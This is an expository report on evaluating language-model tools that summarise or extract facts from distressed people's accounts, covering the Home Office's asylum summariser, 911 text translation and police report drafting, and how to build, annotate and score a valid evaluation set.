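The Home Office now provides all its asylum caseworkers with summaries from its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which uses a language model to turn an interview transcript, sometimes more than 50 pages long, into a short document for the official who decides the claim. A wrong town in one of these summaries could affect whether somebody is allowed to stay in Britain, whereas the same error in a list taken from a Holocaust testimony would mislead a historian. Although the output is prose rather than a form, it can still omit facts, invent them or hide a contradiction.

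*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report, states that the tool runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, is a British digital rights organization that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Newer models might make fewer mistakes, so the tool's error rates don't show what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials, one in May and June 2024 and the other in September and October, in two offices that happened to be available. In the first trial, 60 decision makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both trials, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

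Technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. Staff who used the remaining summaries reported spending 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, which the Home Office describes as a 32% saving. This implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

Six of the 26 users surveyed afterwards (23%) said they weren't fully confident in the summaries. Twenty said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought they contained the right amount of information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so an official who doubted a date had to search for it. Some said they saved little time for this reason.

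| Topic | What the pilot measured | What it left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | The type and number of errors in each |
| Checking | Specialists read every summary | How many faults they missed |
| Applicants | Outcomes were similar for the most common nationality | Error rates for traumatized applicants |
| Time | Staff reported a saving of 23 minutes | How much of the transcript they still read |
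| Decisions | Similar shares passed a quality check | Effects too small for the sample to reveal |

The 9% combines inaccurate summaries with incomplete ones, though the two can have very different consequences. Some of the refugees whom Bögner and colleagues interviewed had barely managed to mention sexual violence before an official moved on. A summary could easily omit such a brief mention and still be accurate about everything it included. The Home Office also did not publish error rates by language. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that interviews with people whose first language isn't English carry extra risks of misinterpretation.

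The specialists' approval is also an uncertain guide to accuracy. Their main job is checking asylum decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), a later report by Britain's borders inspector (ICIBI), says that senior caseworkers found only 38% of the specialists' reviews of decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Checking a summary against a transcript is a different and perhaps easier task, but a second reader should have rechecked some of the summaries that passed.

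The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse, but the comparison was too small to support much confidence in that finding. Reviewers checked only a sample of the 429 logged cases. Even if they had checked all of them, and about half had met the standard, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more.

### What 9% means for each fact

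A summary contains many facts, and a single mistake can be enough for a specialist to reject it. Suppose each of n facts has the same chance p of being wrong, and that mistakes occur independently. Then:

share of summaries with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.09 gives the error rate per fact:

| Facts in a summary | Error rate per fact |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 30 | 0.3% |
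| 100 | 0.1% |

The Home Office didn't publish the number of facts per summary, so the 9% can't be compared with the scores of systems that researchers tested field by field. A rate of 0.3% per fact would be impressive compared with the results of the studies described so far.

The errors are probably not independent, though. When GPT-4 confused husbands with wives in Laato and colleagues' refugee interviews, it made all 17 mistakes in one entry. If each faulty asylum summary had an average of five wrong facts out of 30, the error rate per fact would be 1.5%, nearly five times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

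Omissions complicate the calculation further, because a model that leaves out more facts writes a shorter summary with fewer places to make mistakes. The calculation should therefore count the facts in the transcript that the summary ought to include, though people may disagree about which facts those are. The 9% also depends on how many faults the specialists noticed. If they caught only two-thirds of the faulty summaries, the real share was 13.5%.

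For an applicant, the share of summaries that contain an error matters more than the share of individual facts that are wrong, because even one wrong date of arrest may appear to contradict an earlier interview. Officials often treat such discrepancies as a sign of lying.

### After the rollout

In April 2026, days before the rollout, a member of Parliament asked about the error rates of the Home Office's AI tools. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026). On 28 April, he told Parliament that the summariser had become operational the day before.

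Specialists then checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second assessment (15% of the sample) failed that too. The other 26 did not, so a single specialist's verdict may not be very reliable.

These figures and the pilot's 9%, which Open Rights Group contrasts, are based on different criteria. According to the Home Office's explanation, quoted in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it two or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone doesn't make a summary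 fail. A specialist might still call a summary with a serious gap "not useful". The pilot counted missing information as a fault, so the later figures may understate omissions, and they can't show whether the tool has become worse.

Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This percentage is an estimate based on about 70,000 cases over the period, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, they could estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether the tool had written 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But nearly all the faulty summaries would have reached officials without a specialist having looked at them, which matters a great deal for individual applicants.

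Independent scrutiny has been limited. In June the ICO, which regulates freedom of information, ruled that the Home Office was entitled to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilot (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). In October the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing subjects for the following year's inspections (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The tool was still in use then, and the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

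### Whether officials still read the transcript

The government's main defence is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris described the summary as an aid that nobody can use to make a decision, and said that routine quality checks cover whether staff considered every document. None of the decision makers the Home Office interviewed after the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. If every official reads the whole transcript carefully, a faulty summary should do little harm.

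The critics doubt that this happens. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the transcript. Illingworth observes that the 23 minutes were spent on transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes too far, because knowing the outline of a case can help someone read the transcript faster, and an official who read it weeks ago may only need a reminder. The pilot can't show which of these happened, because it recorded how long people said they took, not what they read.

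Working conditions make the critics' worry more plausible. In the inspector's July 2025 survey of 252 decision makers, 84% said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their output over its quality. Decision makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for either. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but a rule that staff must read everything is still weak evidence that they do.

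The pilot couldn't test how well officials notice a bad summary, because the specialists had already removed the ones they knew to be faulty. The harm from the tool depends on that:

share of cases with an unnoticed fault = share of summaries with a fault × share of those that officials fail to notice

If 9% of summaries are faulty and officials notice nine in ten of the faulty ones, about one case in 110 has an unnoticed fault. If they notice only half, it is about one in 22. The finding that decisions didn't get worse applies to summaries that specialists had screened, but the Home Office put the tool into general use without screening every summary.

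One hint of how often officials notice bad summaries comes from Illingworth, who reports that an inbox for caseworkers to report problems received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, even 1,000 summaries would have included about 150 bad ones. But people often don't report faults, so officials may have noticed and corrected many more than seven.

Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they can't catch errors that an official misses in the AI summary, because the Home Office neither shows it to them nor tells them that it used AI. Johari (2026) objects that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account without attribution. The official can't see where the summary departs from the transcript, or whether the applicant volunteered a fact or only agreed to it. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned concluded that the Home Office's failure to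 follow government guidance on AI was probably unlawful.

Open Rights Group's argument is weaker when it uses national statistics to question the time savings. It found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures also depend on staff numbers, the mix of cases and the size of the backlog. Comparing offices that adopted the tool at different times would have been more informative, but the Home Office introduced it everywhere at once.

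### Texting 911 in another language

Staff at the 911 center described in *LLMs in the Real World* had no evaluation data for their translation tool, so the researchers tried it themselves during a visit in September 2025. Two colleagues who work with refugee and immigrant survivors came with them, one an Arabic speaker and the other a Nepali speaker, and each entered phrases based on real text messages.

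The tool supports Arabic only in its formal written variety, Modern Standard Arabic, while people usually text in their own dialect. It recognizes Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers come from a Bhutanese community that texts in Latin letters. The researchers' colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts reach the center only through one phone company, AT&T.

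The visit by two speakers revealed a fault that an ordinary translation benchmark could easily miss. A model could score very well on formal Arabic and correctly written Nepali but work badly for the people who need the service. The supplier advertises 55 languages, but they don't include all of the county's most common ones. The researchers don't give an error rate, and a visit by two speakers can't produce one.

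The way the tool presents its translations makes errors harder to catch. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the English version but usually can't read the original. The person texting doesn't see the translation or which language the software detected, and isn't told that a machine is translating. If "he is outside" becomes "he is gone", neither is likely to notice. Showing the sender the translation wouldn't always help, since they may not read English, but the dispatcher could at least ask for the address again in different words.

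People who can't text the center without machine translation can usually call instead, because it already provides human interpreters for voice calls. It used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Staff prefer voice calls because they can hear background noise and distress. A fair trial would therefore compare machine-translated texts with interpreted calls, including how long each takes. Texting may still be safer for a woman whose attacker is in the next room.

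### Police reports and emergency calls

Several American police forces use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. This audio is noisy and leaves out what the officer sees. If officers visit the woman whose former partner is outside, their cameras may record her saying that her ribs hurt, but the officer has to add any bruise she doesn't mention.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such software in a medium-sized American police department. Across 85 officers and 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to how long officers took to write a report. This design is stronger than the Home Office's for measuring time, but the trial didn't measure accuracy.

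Accuracy is hard to study if the first draft of a report no longer exists. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a widely used report-writing product from the body-camera maker Axon, didn't keep the original draft. Once an officer has edited the text, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the software or the officer, or how many of the software's mistakes the officer corrected. An evaluator needs the audio, the transcript, the first draft and the signed report to separate the software's errors from the officer's. Milne and colleagues found that officers also make errors in their own statements, so the evaluator should compare the software with officers working alone, not with a perfect report.

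Emergency centers have adopted AI faster than researchers have measured its accuracy on their calls. Carey's survey measured adoption but not how often transcripts contain the right address. Word error rates on police radio are at best a rough guide to accuracy on emergency calls, because radio distorts speech in ways that telephones don't. A center could get a better figure cheaply by measuring accuracy on a random sample of its own calls.

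### What only a field trial can show

A laboratory test can compare a record with the correct one, but it can't show whether a busy call-taker will believe it. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, 2021). Software listened to emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. It alerted the dispatcher to only about half of these, chosen at random.

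On its own, the software detected 85.0% of the confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognized 77.5%. A laboratory test would therefore have predicted a clear benefit from the alerts. But among the calls the software flagged, dispatchers who received alerts recognized 93.1% of confirmed cases and those who received none recognized 90.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dispatchers often already suspected a cardiac arrest, and most of the alerts were false, which gave them a reason to discount the rest. The software is old and made a yes-or-no judgement rather than extracting information, but the result shows that a model's accuracy may be a poor guide to the performance of the service that uses it.

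People can also rely on software too much. For the asylum summaries, the Home Office investigated this only by asking staff, who may not notice that a summary has shaped what they looked for. A trial could instead record which transcript pages each official opened, and for how long. It could also give officials practice cases with planted errors and count how many they caught. Emergency call-takers could do the same exercise with a version of the woman's call in which the software has added "flat 4". If most of them send officers to that flat without asking her for the number, an on-screen warning to check every field isn't enough.

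## What a valid evaluation set must contain

The Home Office's 9% figure is evidence about the summaries in its 2024 pilot, but it is much weaker evidence of how the tool will perform for a traumatized applicant who speaks through an interpreter. Whether a score is good evidence depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Designers of psychological and educational tests call this validity.

### What makes a score valid

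In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on test scores, not of the test itself. He described two main ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. For example, a mathematics exam full of long sentences is unfairly hard for poor readers, and a reading exam is too easy for anyone who already knows the passage.

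The Hangzhou hotline test of language models is too narrow to measure extraction because it reduces a suicide plan to yes or no. It was also unfairly hard for some models because it counted sensible answers in the wrong format as errors, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge may understate what those models can do. Holocaust testimony may be too easy for models that already know the common deportation routes.

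Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, treated validation as an argument that runs from the score to the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. A tester first writes down the intended conclusion, then lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score. Next comes evidence for and against each condition. Finally, the tester narrows the conclusion to whatever the evidence supports. They write the argument as:

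M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured score of a set of models F, A is the list of assumptions, ∧ means "and", and I is the conclusion.

The simplest conclusion to draw from a test score is that the system will do about as well on new accounts of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are enough to support this conclusion. The test accounts must be independent of the system, so nobody can have used them to build it. They must be independent samples from the same population as the new accounts, and there must be enough of them. An emergency center that tests a system on a random sample of last month's calls roughly meets these conditions for next month's calls. A center in another country that relies on the same score also assumes that its callers, phone lines and forms are similar enough, and it needs evidence for that.

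Most published tests would provide weak support for claims like these. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took their test items solely from datasets that were easy to get. Just 16% reported uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52), so the percentages are approximate. The review excluded benchmarks that needed audio, so it doesn't cover speech.

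*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compares medical benchmarks to psychological tests and warns that researchers may be mismeasuring models. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam questions didn't predict performance on real clinical records. Exam questions describe patients in tidy paragraphs, and many synthetic accounts describe victims the same way.

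Testers also can't make up for a weak test by adding results from elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that different groups usually produce the evidence about an AI system in separate studies, which someone combines later. The results may not fit together. Suppose a supplier cites a word error rate of 5% on clear recordings and an F1 of 95% for extraction from typed text. Neither number gives the share of calls with a wrong address, because the extraction score assumes a perfect transcript and the word error rate doesn't show which words were wrong. An evaluation set for spoken accounts therefore has to cover the whole process, from the recording to the finished record.

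### The accounts to include

An evaluation meant to show that officials can safely act on records a system makes from distressed people's accounts needs a core of real accounts from the service that will use the system. The tester should draw these at random and hold them with the narrators' consent. The sample should keep the short, confused and irrelevant calls that researchers usually discard, because the system will receive them in use. Precision measured on a balanced set like the Hangzhou one is far higher than it would be on ordinary calls.

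Evaluators can seldom use real accounts to check whether a record is accurate about the event, so the set also needs accounts of staged events. Each of these needs two reference records, one of the event and one of what the witness said. Some of the witness interviews should imitate a call-taker's quick questions, which staged-event research has seldom used.

The set also needs calm accounts that match the distressed ones. Without them, a tester can't tell whether distress caused the errors, since transcription software also makes mistakes with relaxed speakers in quiet rooms. Deng and colleagues matched their calls on time, gender, marital status and type of call. For extraction, matching the length of the account, the line quality, the speaker's accent and the number of facts would matter more.

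Calm accounts also help to check whether the set measures a distinct ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two tests of one ability should agree with each other more closely than with tests of other abilities. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so almost any two benchmarks correlate. If systems ranked in the same order on distressed accounts as on business forms, the set would be little help in choosing between them. It could still be essential for measuring how many errors each one makes.

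Matched accounts differ in too many small ways to isolate a cause, so the set also needs pairs that differ in only one feature. Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations because language models are sensitive to small changes in their input.

Repeated accounts by the same narrator are the scarcest material. Deng and colleagues kept only the first call from anyone who rang more than once. This is sensible for counting people, but it removes the calls that would test whether software can keep two accounts separate. Since witnesses add details far more often than they contradict themselves, the set should include many pairs of accounts with no contradiction.

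Interpreted accounts should come with the original speech, so that annotators can tell an interpreter's error from a narrator's contradiction. The set should include accounts in dialect, because dialect has led to both bad transcripts and refusals. It should also include children's accounts, because police and courts question many children. Evaluators should report results for each group separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for the smallest group.

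Translating existing accounts is a cheaper way to cover more languages. When Deng and colleagues had a model translate the hotline calls into English, the best system's F1 fell only from 0.907 to 0.891 for high-risk calls and from 0.773 to 0.753 for suicide plans. These small drops are weak evidence that the system would suit English-speaking callers, because they told the model to replace Chinese cultural expressions with English equivalents, and a model translating a garbled sentence will probably tidy it up as well. Deng and colleagues call the exercise a simplified approximation.

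For every field, the set needs some accounts in which the narrator never gives the fact. The maritime distress test had no penalty for inventing a missing fact. Blank fields are easy to label. In Laato and colleagues' refugee interviews, each annotator correctly left empty more than 99% of the fields that had no answer. The most useful blanks are those a model is likely to fill with a guess, such as when a caller gives her street and building but not her flat, or a survivor says only that a train took her to "the camp".

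Finally, the set should keep the audio, the interviewer's words and a careful human transcript. Testers can then run a system on the audio and again on the transcript. A fact that the system extracts only from the transcript was lost in automatic transcription.

### How to annotate them

For each field, annotators should record the value, its status label, the words that support it, and where those words occur in the recording. Laato and colleagues' annotators listed hobbies as plain text without marking where they found them. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a tester checking whether a system took "Monday" from the right sentence needs to know which sentence that is. Hossain and Karmaker had models copy clauses word for word, which makes each answer easy to check.

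Annotators should also record who raised the fact and whether the narrator volunteered it or agreed to it. They should record whom the fact concerns, because models sometimes attach it to the wrong person.

The time anchor shows when a fact was true and whether it still is. Scores on Byun and colleagues' labels for suicidal thoughts show why this needs its own test. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 0.883 for ongoing active suicidal thoughts but 0.545 for past ones. It scored zero on past passive thoughts, such as having once wished not to wake up, as did most of the other models of that period listed with it. The scores imply that the test had only about 11 posts with past active thoughts and perhaps four with past passive thoughts, too few for the exact figures to mean much. An evaluation set would need many more accounts of danger that is over.

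Here is part of a reference record for the woman's call.

| Field | Value | Status | Supporting words | Raised by | When true | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location | Car outside | Stated | "He's sat in his car" (0:10) | Caller | Now | Agree |
| Weapon | Knife / none seen | Contradicted | "He had a knife" (0:40); "I didn't see one" (5:05) | Caller, then call-taker | Monday; unclear whether he has it now | A: contradicted; B: uncertain |
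| Act | Held her arm | Stated | "He's got hold of my arm" (1:10) | Caller | Monday, though she used the present tense | Agree |
| Day of attack | Monday, earlier Tuesday | Corrected | "Tuesday" (1:20); "no, Monday" (2:25) | Caller | – | Agree |
| Children at the address | No | Denied | "They're at my mum's" (2:30) | Caller | Now | Agree |
| Flat number | None | Never mentioned, not asked | None | Nobody | – | Agree |

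The coders have good reason to disagree about the weapon. Coder A thinks the woman took back her first statement. Coder B thinks Daniel could have had a knife she didn't see, so her two statements might both be true. The audio can't settle this, so the reference should keep both labels and count either as correct, but count "knife, stated" as wrong.

Two people should code every account separately, from the audio, before they see any model's answer. They will often disagree. Laato and colleagues' two annotators agreed at an F1 of 83.4%, then discussed every difference and settled on one version, which was much closer to one annotator's list than to the other's. For lists of hobbies, the difference probably came from missed items, but in accounts of violence, a single agreed version can erase a real ambiguity. A third person should review the disagreements, correcting plain mistakes and keeping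 both answers where the account supports both.

Annotation is slow. The business-document benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues took almost two hours per document to annotate. At that rate, double coding 300 accounts would take nearly 1,200 hours, and half-hour calls would take longer.

Models could do some of the labeling. Hossain and Karmaker had one person extract everything by hand from 100 pairs of texts, and the models' labels matched that person's extractions with precision and recall above 90%. But those texts were edited news articles and reviews, and a model that labels distressed speech may miss the same things as the models under test. It would be safer to let models suggest passages only after both coders have finished.

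### How existing resources compare

None of the resources that researchers have used so far comes close to meeting all these requirements, though several meet one or two well.

| Resource | Real distressed narrators | Event known independently | Controlled comparison | Repeated accounts | Absent facts scored | Form of account | Reference record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline calls (Deng and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly, matched calls | No | Partly; "no" can mean nobody asked | Machine transcript, both speakers | Four yes/no labels |
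| Maritime messages (Atia and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, noise and signal words | No | No | Synthetic audio, no questions | Six values, no status |
| Paired texts (Hossain and Karmaker) | No | No | No | Partly, different writers | No | Written texts | Copied clauses, no fields |
| Holocaust testimonies (Wagner and colleagues) | Yes, decades later | No | No | No | No | Human transcript | Places, for six interviews |
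| Refugee interviews (Laato and colleagues) | No, calm subject | No | No | No | Yes | Written summary | Values tied to a person |
| Shooting survivors (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Transcript | Themes, no facts |
| Asylum summaries (Home Office) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Transcript | Accept or reject |

The third column is empty because staged-event experiments, where researchers know what happened, have mostly tested interviewers and witnesses rather than extraction. Researchers who still have recordings from these experiments could add a field-by-field reference record and reuse the recordings to test extraction, if the volunteers' consent allows it.

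Combining the resources wouldn't fill the gaps. The maritime messages show what radio noise does to a fluent synthetic voice, and the hotline calls show how models classify real callers. Neither shows whether a system can extract an address from a frightened person on a noisy line, because noise and fear together may cause more errors than their separate effects would predict.

The hotlines and the Home Office are best placed to build a better evaluation set. They have real accounts, trained staff and some record of what those staff concluded, but they lack annotations of individual facts. The Home Office also noted that it hadn't chosen its pilot offices to represent the others. It could avoid this problem by drawing transcripts at random from all its offices.

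### Obtaining and holding real accounts

Hotline research has mostly relied on telling callers that research will take place. In Hangzhou, callers first hear a recorded message that the hotline will record the conversation and use it anonymously for research and to improve the service. An ethics committee approved the Hangzhou study. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) used calls to a Beijing hotline that played a similar message. The 1,284 callers were aged 11 to 67.

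A message like this gives notice, which is weaker than consent. A caller who is thinking of suicide can refuse only by hanging up, and an 11-year-old may not understand the message at all. Notice may be defensible when a hospital studies its own calls, but it's a poor basis for a test set that strangers will use for years.

The Murad Code, a 2022 code of conduct named after the Yazidi survivor Nadia Murad, sets a stricter standard for investigators, journalists, researchers and others who collect accounts from survivors of wartime sexual violence. Under the code, they should collect an account only if doing so adds value, and should respect the survivor's control over what happens to it. This favours building an evaluation set from existing recordings rather than new interviews. It also means asking for consent to each use separately, since a woman might let the police test software on her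 call but not send it to an AI company, and might agree to share the words but not her voice. Nobody should ask her during the emergency, and she should know that refusing won't affect the help she gets.

Asylum applicants may doubt that last promise, because the organization asking for the interview also decides their claim. The Home Office also doesn't tell them when it has used AI, and people can't agree to help test a tool they don't know exists. An independent body could ask for consent after the claim is finished.

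Asking for consent months later would probably leave the set with too few accounts from people in the worst situations, because those who can be reached and agree are probably safer and better recovered than those who can't or don't. A service can estimate this bias by comparing its consenting callers with all its callers on simple measures, such as call length and how many calls mention a weapon, without anyone outside the service reading the other accounts.

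Names are easy to remove, but the main risk comes from other details. The person most likely to recognize the woman's call is Daniel, who knows about the keys, the ribs and the Monday. For testing, replacing each identifying detail with an invented one of the same kind is better than deleting it. The replacements have to be consistent, so that if "Monday" becomes "Thursday", the mistaken "Tuesday" becomes "Friday". In audio, this would mean splicing in another voice at exactly the words that matter most, and the woman's own voice would still identify her. Accounts also name people who never consented, such as her children and her mother.

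Testers can borrow storage practices from the Berkeley Protocol, the standards that the United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, produced for investigations that use online material. It calls for investigators to collect only what they need, keep it secure and record how they handled it. It also recommends computing a hash of each file, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Testers could keep sealed originals in this way and work with altered copies.

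The two codes have conflicting priorities on withdrawal. The Berkeley Protocol stresses preservation because it deals with possible evidence, while the Murad Code stresses the survivor's control. A test set isn't evidence, so a narrator who changes her mind should be able to have every copy of her account deleted, which is possible only if the holder knows where every copy is. Because deleting accounts changes the scores slightly, the holder would number each version of the set, and testers would report which version they used.

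Annotators also need protection. *Algorithmic Witnessing* (2026), a review of AI and trauma testimony, lists the emotional demands of bearing witness among the reasons capable listeners are scarce. Someone coding assault calls all day is under the same emotional strain but can't help the callers. Annotators should be able to limit their hours, read a transcript before hearing the recording, and pass on an account they can't face. Another annotator should then code it, because dropping the accounts that upset annotators would leave the most violent ones out of the evaluation set.

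If the set is released publicly, narrators can no longer withdraw their accounts, and the accounts may enter the training data of future models. Evaluators can instead keep the set private and run submitted models on it themselves. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, does this with 359 of its tasks and publishes another 359. If the two halves are equally difficult, a model that scores 95% on the public half and 80% on the private half has probably seen the public tasks in training. All real accounts of trauma should be kept private, and invented ones published to show developers the format.

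Developers can gradually fit a system to hidden accounts without reading them, for example by submitting 50 versions and keeping the one that scores best. Whoever holds the accounts can reduce this by limiting how often each developer submits.

The hardest case is a commercial model that runs only on its owner's computers, as the strongest models usually do. Deng and colleagues ran their de-identified transcripts through several AI companies' online services. The holder should have a contract that forbids the company to keep the accounts or train on them, and should tell narrators about it when asking for consent. If a company refuses these terms, testers can test its model only on staged or synthetic accounts, or on real ones whose narrators gave special consent, and they should report that its score isn't comparable with the others.

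### Whether synthetic accounts can replace real ones

These difficulties make invented accounts attractive. A model can write thousands of them without exposing anyone, the reference record exists from the start, and the whole set can be published. Testers can also invent dangerous combinations too rare to collect, such as a child whispering in dialect while someone breaks down a door.

Atia and colleagues created synthetic maritime messages partly because large labelled collections of real distress calls are hard to get. They cite research in which synthetic benchmarks came close to real ones for some language tasks but not for others, depending partly on the biases of the model that generated them. They conclude that synthetic data is a controlled resource for experiments but not a direct substitute for real data, and that their system needs testing on real radio traffic before use. It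 remains an open question whether a good enough synthetic set could justify using a system without testing it on real accounts.

One reason for doubt is that a model often writes an account and its field values together, as it did for the maritime messages, so the values fit the fields neatly. A frightened caller, who isn't working from a form, may mention a smell of petrol that fits no field, or half a name that could belong to two people. A model writing an account around a form will seldom include such details unless asked.

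A model may also have an advantage when it extracts information from accounts it wrote. GPT-4o-mini wrote the maritime messages and later extracted the fields from transcripts of them. Noise had damaged the wording, but the underlying phrases were still the model's own. Testers can reduce this bias by using several models as writers and separately reporting each system's score on its own writing.

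Defenders of synthetic accounts can reply that these are faults of particular datasets. BN and colleagues' synthetic patients spoke in turns about a third as long as real ones, but a tester could measure that and ask for longer turns. Newer models write much more convincingly than those of 2024. Testers could keep correcting the differences until specialists couldn't tell synthetic accounts from real ones.

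Comparing synthetic accounts with real ones and correcting the differences is a reasonable way to improve them, but it requires real accounts and corrects only the differences that somebody thought to measure. A synthetic account that looks real to a specialist also may not cause the same errors in software as a real one. Training the model that writes the synthetic accounts on real ones might capture the unmeasured differences, but the model could then repeat survivors' own words, which brings back the privacy problem.

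Running the same systems on synthetic and real accounts would show whether synthetic ones are an adequate substitute. Suppose three systems get the address wrong in 2%, 4% and 6% of synthetic calls, and in 9%, 15% and 21% of real ones. The order is the same, so a center choosing between them could have relied on the synthetic test. But a center that accepted any system with an error rate below 5% would have approved two that far exceed that rate on real calls. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for extraction from distressed accounts. The finding that medical exam scores don't predict performance on real records is a reason not to assume that synthetic results would hold for real accounts.

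For now, synthetic accounts are good enough for developing a system, comparing pairs of accounts that differ in one feature, and rejecting a system that fails on them, but approving a system requires real accounts. Testers may need fewer real recordings if they also use re-enactments. With a narrator's consent, they could take a transcript, replace the names, places and dates, and have an actor perform it with the original pauses and interruptions. This would keep the real order, gaps and corrections while removing the narrator's voice. It would also replace the narrator's fear with an actor's idea of it, so testers would still need a smaller set of original recordings to check whether that changes the system's errors.

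## How to score a system

The imaginary system in the opening example had an F1 of 0.71 on the woman's call. Its record included a flat number she never mentioned and a day she had taken back, and it listed a knife as a settled fact. Another system might get those three fields right but write "Darren" for Daniel and "husband" for former partner. Its F1 would be 0.75, nearly the same, although only the first record would send officers to the wrong flat.

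### A rate for each kind of error

The reference record gives every field a status, which limits the mistakes a system can make there. For example, only a corrected field can hold an outdated value. Each of the first system's rates below is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of fields where that error could have happened.

| Rate | What it divides | On this call |
|---|---|---|
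| Omission | Blank fields among those with something to find | 0 of 8 |
| Wrong value | Wrong entries among stated and denied fields | 0 of 6 |
| Outdated value | Old values among corrected fields | 1 of 1 |
| False resolution | Single settled values among contradicted fields | 1 of 1 |
| Preserved conflict | Entries with both values among contradicted fields | 0 of 1 |
| Fabrication | Filled fields among those never mentioned | 1 of 2 |
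| Correct blank | Empty fields among those never mentioned | 1 of 2 |

One call is far too little data to estimate a rate, but the same counts over hundreds of calls show which errors a system tends to make. The rates of false resolutions and preserved conflicts needn't add up to 100%, because a system can also leave a contradicted field blank. A system could preserve every conflict by marking every field as contradicted, so testers also need to measure the share of uncontradicted fields it marks that way.

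Fabrication can also be measured as a share of the fields the system filled. Here, one of the nine values it filled in had no basis in the call. This rate matters more to someone reading finished records, but it depends on base rates, so it won't carry over to a service with a different mix of calls.

An overall score hides these differences. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, which describes the scoring for a 1993 competition between extraction systems, gives an example of three imaginary systems with the same overall error rate, 73%. One filled ten fields that should have been blank and had an F1 of 37%. Another left those fields blank but had a lower F1, 33%. This happens because a wrong value lowers both precision and recall, while an invented one lowers only precision.

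Chinchor and Sundheim left correct blanks out of their scores. Weak systems leave many fields blank because they fail to find the information, and counting those blanks as successes would have changed the ranking of all 17 systems in the previous competition. That is a good reason to keep correct blanks out of a total, but reporting them as a separate rate beside the omission rate does no harm, because a system that leaves everything blank would score 100% on both.

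*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for filled and blank fields. At a German hospital, physicians checked 7,326 fields that a language model had filled in or left blank after processing the files of 99 lymphoma patients. They accepted 96.4% of the values it gave and 96.8% of the fields it left blank. But they accepted only 69.8% of the date fields it left blank, and ten of the 74 fields on the form accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. The date of death or last follow-up was right for only 55 patients. Dates were difficult because a file often contained several events that could have been the right one, which is also a problem in accounts of repeated assaults. The physicians saw each answer before judging it, so they may have accepted some plausible mistakes.

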